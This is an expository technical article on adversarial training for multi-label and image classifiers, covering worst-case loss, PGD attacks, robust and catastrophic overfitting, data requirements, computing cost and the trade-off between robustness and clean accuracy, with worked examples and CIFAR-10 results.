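# Adversarial training with worst-case samples for multi-label classifiers

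## Multi-label classifiers, worst-case loss and adversarial training

A multi-label classifier decides, for each label in a fixed list, whether that label applies to an input. A photograph can show a person, a sheep and a car, for example, and a chest X-ray can show two diseases. An attacker can make many of the labels wrong at once with a single small change to the input, sometimes one too small for a human to notice. Adversarial training defends against such attacks. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and the classifier learns from the changed example instead of the original.

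Adversarial training aims to lower the classifier's worst-case loss on the training examples. This leaves open whether it also helps on new data and how much it reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. With many labels, finding the most damaging change to an input also becomes a hard search problem. Stating these questions precisely requires some definitions.

### One score per label

The more familiar kind of classifier picks one class out of many. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the network computes one number per class and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training minimises the categorical cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of "dog" lowers the total probability of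 the other classes.

A multi-label classifier can assign high probabilities to several labels at once, such as 0.98 to "person" and 0.97 to "sheep" in the same picture, because the probabilities do not have to sum to 1. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design, in which the network computes one score per label and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each score separately to get a probability between 0 and 1. The total loss is the sum of one binary loss per label.

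Write $x$ for the input and $m$ for the number of labels. Set $y_j = +1$ if label $j$ truly applies and $y_j = -1$ if it does not, and let $h_j(x)$ be the classifier's score for that label. The classifier predicts the label when the score is above a threshold, usually 0, which is the same as a probability of 0.5 after the sigmoid. The product $y_j h_j(x)$ is the margin. It is positive when the decision is right, and its size is the distance of the score from the threshold. In these terms the loss is

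$$L(h(x), y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_j h_j(x)}\right).$$

This is binary cross-entropy summed over the labels, written with margins instead of probabilities. A label with a large positive margin adds almost nothing to the loss. A label exactly on the threshold adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, and a misclassified one adds more.

*JMA* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, notes that $n$ labels give $2^n$ combinations (some may be impossible in practice). A classifier that makes 16 yes-or-no decisions therefore has 65,536 possible answers, compared with 16 for a classifier that picks one of 16 classes.

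Labels can be related even when a classifier decides on each one separately. The simplest approach trains one independent binary classifier per label, and Tarekegn, Ullah and Alaya Cheikh (2024), in *Deep Learning for Multi-Label Learning*, criticize it for ignoring how labels depend on one another and occur together. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a board, which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard in a street. In an attack, the labels are linked even without such dependencies, because every score is a function of the same input and an attacker cannot change that input for one label only.

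### The worst case within a budget

Whether a classifier withstands attack depends on which attacks are allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set of allowed perturbations around each input. The set normally contains every change $\delta$ whose size in a chosen norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. They use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, use the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of $\delta$. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable, because changing each of 10,000 pixel values by $\varepsilon$ produces a change of Euclidean length $100\varepsilon$.

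The budget also has to be small enough that the true labels stay the same. If someone paints the sheep out of a picture, a classifier that drops the label "sheep" has made no mistake.

For $n$ training examples, the worst-case empirical loss is

$$\hat{R}_\varepsilon(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(h(x_i + \delta_i), y_i).$$

That is, take the highest loss within the budget around each example, then average. Adversarial risk is the same quantity over the whole data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, including inputs the classifier has never seen:

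$$R_\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(h(x + \delta), y) \right].$$

With a budget of zero the two reduce to the ordinary training loss and the ordinary expected loss.

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the worst case as mild as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(h_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i).$$

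The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against it. Mądry and colleagues define the objective over the whole data distribution, which the training set approximates in practice. For each batch, the algorithm holds the parameters fixed and searches for a damaging $\delta_i$ for each example, typically with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss while staying within the budget. It then updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs as it would on ordinary data.

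Mądry and colleagues favor this objective because a good solution amounts to a guarantee. If the highest loss within the budget is small, no attack within the budget works, including attacks not yet invented. In the multi-label loss above, every wrong label adds at least $\log 2$ to the total, so the number of labels that an allowed perturbation can make wrong is at most the worst-case loss divided by $\log 2$.

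This needs the true maximum, but an attack like PGD gives only a lower bound on it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading that bound can be by testing published defences for image classifiers against stronger attacks. One defence, PixelDefend, had 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation but less than 10% under the stronger attack. Another, a denoising method, fell from 75% to 0%. A figure for robust accuracy (accuracy on perturbed inputs) therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack and the budget. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed inputs) is easier to trust because measuring it doesn't require searching for a maximum.

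$\hat{R}_\varepsilon$ can also be lower than $R_\varepsilon$, because a classifier can fit its training examples so closely that it resists every allowed change to them and still fail on slightly altered versions of new inputs. A better attack does not close this gap, which comes from too little data rather than a weak search for worst-case changes.

### Why attack several labels

An attack on a single-label classifier either works or doesn't, but with several labels the attacker can choose which ones to change. Yang and colleagues give the example of stalkerware, apps that secretly monitor someone's phone. Such an app can deserve many labels, and its makers have reason to hide the worst ones, such as recording calls remotely or opening private files, by making small changes to the program. They leave a milder function like GPS tracking visible so that the app passes for a parental-control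 tool. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a spammer who wants a filter to miss the advertising in an image but still recognise the scenery, so that a recommendation system sends the image to people who like scenery. In their formulation, the attacker specifies one set of labels to change and another to keep fixed, and looks for the smallest perturbation that does both.

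To measure how exposed a classifier is in general, Yang and colleagues drop the named targets and simply count. For one input, the count is the largest number of labels that any single allowed perturbation can make wrong:

$$C(x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_j h_j(x + \delta) \le 0 \,\right].$$

The classifier's attackability is the average of $C$ over inputs. This is the worst-case empirical loss when the logarithmic loss is replaced by a count of errors.

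### Two labels and one budget

Suppose an input has two features and two labels, both truly present. The label scores are linear, with weights $(3, 4)$ for the first label and $(4, -3)$ for the second. Both margins are 1.2, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.3.

Each weight vector has length 5, so a perturbation in the opposite direction lowers the score by five times the perturbation's length. Bringing one label to its threshold therefore takes a perturbation of length $1.2/5 = 0.24$, which is within the budget. (Yang and colleagues use this ratio of margin to gradient length to estimate how easily an attacker can flip a label.) With the full budget, the perturbation $(-0.18, -0.24)$ lowers the first score by 1.5, from 1.2 to $-0.3$, and flips the first label. The perturbation $(-0.24, 0.18)$ does the same for the second. Someone who tested the labels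 one at a time would conclude that both can be flipped.

They can't fall together. The two weight vectors are perpendicular, so the perturbation that flips the first label does nothing at all to the second: $4 \times (-0.18) - 3 \times (-0.24) = 0$. Bringing both scores down to zero means solving

$$3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = -1.2, \qquad 4\delta_1 - 3\delta_2 = -1.2,$$

and the only solution is $\delta = (-0.336, -0.048)$, which has length 0.34. Pushing both scores below zero takes a longer perturbation still. Nothing within the budget of 0.3 flips both labels, so $C = 1$, where adding up the single-label attacks would give 2. One of the attacks that Song and colleagues propose repeats a calculation of this kind, with as many equations as the attacker has labels to control.

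Whether one perturbation can flip both labels depends on the angle between their weight vectors. If both labels had the weights $(3, 4)$, a perturbation of length 0.24 would flip both. If the weights were exactly opposite, lowering one score would raise the other, so no perturbation would flip both. With these margins, a budget of 0.3 is enough to flip both labels whenever the angle is below about 74 degrees.

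Song and colleagues leave aside models that consist of one independent classifier per label, because existing attacks can deal with each part. That seems too quick, since the two scores in the example share no weights but the budget still ties them together. Perpendicular weights do make things easier for the stalkerware author, who wants to remove one label and leave the other alone.

The loss behaves similarly. On the unperturbed input, the summed loss is 0.53. If each label could be perturbed separately, the two worst-case losses would add up to 1.71, but the joint maximum is only 1.25. The attacker reaches it by splitting the budget evenly, which lowers both scores to about 0.14 without flipping either label. The perturbation $(-0.18, -0.24)$ does flip a label, but its loss is only 1.12. The perturbed input with the highest training loss therefore need not be the one with the most wrong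 labels, and whoever designs the training has to choose between them. The bound from the loss still holds, because each wrong label contributes at least 0.69, so a maximum loss of 1.25 allows at most one wrong label.

An attacker might try to flip any set of labels together. Two labels give only three such sets, which can be worked through by hand, but 16 labels give 65,535, and exact search soon becomes impractical as the number of labels grows.

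### Measuring performance

The share of correct label decisions is a poor measure of a multi-label classifier, because most labels are absent from most inputs. VOC2012, a standard collection of photographs, has 20 labels and an average of 1.39 per picture, according to Yang and colleagues, so a classifier that never predicts a label would get 93% of the decisions right.

The F1 score gets around this by leaving correct absences out. For one label, let $tp$ be the number of true positives, $fp$ the false positives and $fn$ the false negatives. Precision is $tp/(tp+fp)$, the share of predictions that are right, and recall is $tp/(tp+fn)$, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

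$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}.$$

With many labels there are two common ways to combine the counts:

$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\sum_j tp_j}{\sum_j (2\,tp_j + fp_j + fn_j)}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{2\,tp_j}{2\,tp_j + fp_j + fn_j}.$$

Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels before computing the score, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 gives each label the same weight, however rare it is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, argue that macro-F1 in effect favours rare labels, since even a weak classifier with a well-chosen threshold scores high on a common one. The two scores can differ widely. Before any attack, Yang and colleagues' classifier for satellite images has a micro-F1 of 0.82 and a macro-F1 of 0.36.

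Two different formulas are called macro-F1. The one above, which Wu and Zhou (2016) also give in *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures*, averages the labels' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the labels first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Zhu and colleagues list it, as CF1, among the main measures for multi-label images. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For example, suppose one label has perfect precision and almost no recall, and a second label has the reverse. Both F1 scores are close to zero, but average precision and average recall are both about one half, and so is their harmonic mean.

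Either version depends on the thresholds. An attack that lowers a score without taking it past the threshold leaves F1 where it was. Mean average precision (mAP) and AUC ignore thresholds and look only at the order of the scores. For one label, sort the test inputs from the highest score to the lowest, and let $P_k$ and $R_k$ be the precision and recall among the top $k$. Average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k P_k \,(R_k - R_{k-1}),$$

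and mAP is its mean over the labels. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a plainer reading, which *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives: it is the probability that a random input with the label scores higher than a random input without it. Studies with many labels often average it over them. An attack that lowered every input's score for a label by the same amount would leave AP and AUC unchanged, even if it flipped predictions everywhere.

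AUC tends to look better than AP when a label is rare. If a label applies to two of ten inputs and the classifier ranks those two first and fourth, AP is 0.75 and AUC is 0.875. Adding ninety inputs without the label, all ranked at the bottom, leaves AP at 0.75 but raises AUC to 0.99, even though the two false alarms near the top remain. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) gives formulas in which both measures subtract an average false-positive rate from one. The precision-based measure first divides that rate by the share of all inputs that score above the threshold, so false alarms among the highest scores count more.

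## Training on worst-case images: the CIFAR-10 experiments

Much of the evidence on adversarial training comes from image classifiers that pick one class per picture. Mądry and colleagues ran the experiments that later work followed, using two standard datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. Their procedure works with any differentiable loss, so it can adversarially train a multi-label classifier when the loss is a sum of one binary loss per label.

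### One training step

The algorithm takes a batch of training images and perturbs each one separately. It starts by adding random noise to each pixel value, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 could start anywhere from 112 to 128.

Next comes PGD. The algorithm computes the loss on the noisy image and its gradient $g$ with respect to the pixel values. A small further change $s$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i s_i$. If no pixel value may move by more than $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every value moves by exactly $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. A PGD step makes that move and then clips the result:

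$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}\, \nabla_x L(h_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big).$$

The clipping step is the projection, which returns any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. If the pixel above starts at 123 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection clips to 128. It stays there unless the sign of its gradient changes, which can happen because all the other pixels are changing too.

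After the last step, the algorithm updates the network's weights on the perturbed images, with their original labels. Each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several starts within one batch.

They also checked how good a maximum PGD finds by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at perturbations that lay far apart but had almost the same loss, with no outliers, so one run seems to do about as well as many. They acknowledge that every run could have missed an isolated, much higher maximum.

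### Danskin's theorem

The weight update takes a shortcut. Training is supposed to lower the worst-case loss on an image,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(h_\theta(x+\delta), y),$$

and the maximising $\delta$ changes whenever the parameters $\theta$ change. The update ignores this. It treats the perturbation as a constant and differentiates the loss with respect to $\theta$ alone.

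Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact (closed and bounded, in this case), and the loss must be differentiable in $\theta$ with a gradient that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ then attains the maximum,

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(h_\theta(x+\delta^*), y).$$

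A small change to $\theta$ alters the loss at $\delta^*$ and also moves the maximiser. Moving the maximiser has no first-order effect on the maximum loss, because no small allowed move away from a maximum raises the loss to first order.

Real networks violate the smoothness condition because their ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless, since the kinks take up no volume and training will practically never land on one.

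The inexact maximum is a more serious problem. PGD finds a local maximum, but the theorem needs a global one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that for this reason the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation may be useless for training, or even zero, in which case training stalls although a more damaging perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least makes progress against attacks within that region, though this is a much weaker guarantee than progress against the whole budget.

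Ties cause trouble even when the attack is perfect. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample in which the step raises it, whatever the learning rate. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the losses depend on two parameters as

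$$L_1 = 1 + 2\theta_1 + \theta_2, \qquad L_2 = 1 - \theta_1 + \theta_2.$$

At $\theta = (0, 0)$ both losses equal 1. The gradient of $L_1$ is $(2, 1)$, and a step against it with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to $(-0.2, -0.1)$. This lowers $L_1$ to 0.5 but raises $L_2$ to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Moving to $(0, -0.1)$ instead would have lowered both losses to 0.9. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties have a similar effect when the step is large enough, and the 100,000 restarts suggest that near-ties are common.

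Latorre and colleagues propose a direction that is consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than ordinary PGD training early on, and it was more stable. Ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values), and they say that current theory can't explain why. The evidence for the shortcut is therefore experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily on both collections.

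### The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and trained a small convolutional network against 40 PGD steps. Without adversarial training, the network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack, which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of the clean images correctly, 93.2% after 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% after their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

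CIFAR-10 was harder. The table gives the accuracy of their larger network on the 10,000 test images after three kinds of training, with a budget of 8.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD. The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images better than clean ones, because the single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network could learn to recognise them.

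Network size also mattered. A smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 43.7% accuracy against 20 PGD steps. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same class after PGD training, although they could learn the digits from unperturbed images.

These figures were the best at the time. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked two newer CIFAR-10 networks with the same budget, and the networks' accuracies under attack were about 67% and 71%.

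### Robust overfitting

A steadily falling loss on perturbed training images shows that the worst-case empirical loss is falling, at least as far as PGD can measure it. To see how robustness on new images changes during training, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured the robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) throughout, using ten PGD steps.

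The schedule ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on the training images kept falling.

Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every collection they tried. The table compares the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest robust test error to the network at the end of training. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photos.

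| Collection and budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, the clean error fell slightly while the robust error rose, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet result is less clear because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, its results fluctuated a lot, and its clean error rose too.

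The same attack had little success on the training images but succeeded on the test images, so a weak attack doesn't explain the pattern. Larger networks didn't prevent it. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, but left a seven-point gap between them.

Early stopping is the remedy for this overfitting. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, measured the network's error on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. For a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalizing large weights left the error above 50%, masking random patches of the images gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave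 49.1%.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust errors, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a clear advance. That figure came from a checkpoint soon after the first cut in the learning rate. With the same network and the same attack, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3%. (The developers of TRADES and Rice and colleagues each picked the checkpoint with the best test results, which flatters both methods.)

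Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that some networks can fit the perturbed training images perfectly and still do well on new ones, if the classes are well separated and the data and budget meet certain conditions. They construct these networks directly, so the proof doesn't show that training would find them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack maximises the same smooth loss that the network minimises, which is only a stand-in for the number of errors. The two-label example had a similar mismatch, since the perturbation with the highest loss flipped no label. The thesis changes the attack to maximise the amount by which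 a wrong class outscores the right one, and reports that robust overfitting disappears. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate it.

### How much data robustness needs

One explanation for the gap between training and test images is that the training sets are too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% on both training and test images. They then studied a model simple enough that they could work out exactly how many training examples robustness requires.

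The model has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its entries are typically about 1 in size, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. For large $d$ the noise in any single entry therefore swamps the signal, and a classifier has to combine many entries.

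One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses $w = y_1 x_1$ as its weight vector and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The signal in this score is $\theta^* \cdot \theta^* = d$. The noise is of order $\sigma^2 \sqrt{d}$, which is a small constant times $d$, so it rarely outweighs the signal and the error is at most 1%.

An attacker who can change every entry by $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The entries of $w$ are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the attack removes about $\varepsilon d \sigma$, which is of order $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. For a fixed budget and large $d$, this is more than the whole signal. Averaging $n$ examples instead of using one shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The attack then removes about $\varepsilon d \sigma / \sqrt{n}$, which drops below $d$ once $n$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2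 \sigma^2$, or roughly

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, up to a constant factor, for budgets up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer (the two bounds differ by a factor of $\log d$). For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the actual ratio could differ because real photographs are not Gaussian and the constants matter.

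The need for extra data depends on the distribution. In a second model, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST is close to this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned to do something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of them rescaled the image and cut off values below a threshold. When Schmidt and colleagues built thresholds into an MNIST network by hand, it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

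They also trained networks on subsets of real image datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

Not all of the extra images need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust risk into ordinary accuracy and the stability of predictions under perturbation, and measuring stability requires no labels. Rice and colleagues tested a related idea by adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Together with early stopping, this cut the robust test error on CIFAR-10 to 40.2%, and it was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that training images generated by diffusion models also improve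 the results, and that better diffusion models improve them further.

*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that, for a class of perturbations that people can see, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on new data when training examples are scarce, although it helps when there are enough.

### The computing cost

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, which is about as much work as a weight update. Training with $K$ steps therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,418 minutes for seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and 780 minutes for ordinary training.

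Their faster method uses each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so it updates the weights and the perturbation together. To let a perturbation build up over several steps, it trains on each batch $m$ times in a row and makes $m$ times fewer passes through the data. With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes and gave a robust accuracy of 46.8% against 20 PGD steps, compared with 45.8% for seven-step training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still trains its networks this way.

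Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to single-step training in *Fast is better than free*. They found that networks trained with FGSM do resist PGD if the perturbation starts from random noise instead of zero. Their best version takes one step of $1.25\varepsilon$ from this noise and clips the result. It trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while the original PGD code took more than 80 hours on their hardware.

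Wong and colleagues got most of that speedup from a different network, a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the single step. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step made training nearly three times faster. In longer runs, PGD training was also more robust, reaching 50.7% after 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% after 12 minutes for single-step training.

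Single-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started the attack from zero, or doubled the step size to $2\varepsilon$, accuracy against PGD ended at 0%, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in robust overfitting, the network fails against PGD even on its own training images. The training loss is low only because the single-step attack no longer finds the damaging perturbations.

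*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines such a collapse. In one epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5%. More frequent checkpoints showed that most of the fall took place within about 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. The loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal to return to the robust weights.

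To keep training from collapsing, Pan tests the network with PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy drops too far. The training attack is still a single step from a random start, and the loss also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Robust accuracy with the reset reached 50.45% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

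Recent single-step methods can match or beat some multi-step ones. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a single-step method that outperforms two multi-step methods on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computation. That comparison uses ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15% against AutoAttack, a quarter of a percentage point above the multi-step method in the comparison, with roughly half the computation.

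## The cost in clean accuracy: a two-feature model and the image benchmarks

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight points, and the drop grows with the budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that reached 92.2% clean accuracy without adversarial training, then trained it against three budgets. They also tried mixed batches, in which half the images were unperturbed. The robust accuracies in the table are for attacks with the same budget as in training.

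| Budget | Clean | Robust | Clean, mixed batches | Robust, mixed batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

Mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch recovered some clean accuracy but reduced robustness by about as much. Dual batch normalisation also trains on both kinds of image, but normalises them separately. Larger perturbation budgets lower clean accuracy further. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a single-step method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 89.0% at a budget of 2/255 to 71.1% at 12/255.

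Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few images, the perturbed copies acted like extra data and made the network more accurate, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually the normally trained network was more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether this loss comes from current training methods and datasets or would remain even with a perfect method and unlimited data.

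### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple distribution in which the loss is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features that lean slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

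Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The average therefore acts as a second feature that is more accurate than the strong one.

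An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or $2\eta$, can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, because that would require moving it by at least 1.

A classifier could try to combine the two kinds of feature. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what any combination can achieve: if the clean error is at most $e$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, robust accuracy is at most

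$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e.$$

The proof compares attacked inputs with clean ones. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $b$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so that

$$e = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose label and strong feature are both $+1$. The result follows exactly the same distribution as clean inputs with the label $-1$ and a wrong strong feature. On those clean inputs, the answer $+1$ is an error. On the attacked input it is correct. Averaged over the two labels, the classifier therefore gets these attacked inputs right with frequency $b$. By the same argument, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right with frequency $a$. Its accuracy under this attack is

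$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\,a + (1-p)\,b\big) = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e,$$

where the inequality only needs $p$ to be at least one half.

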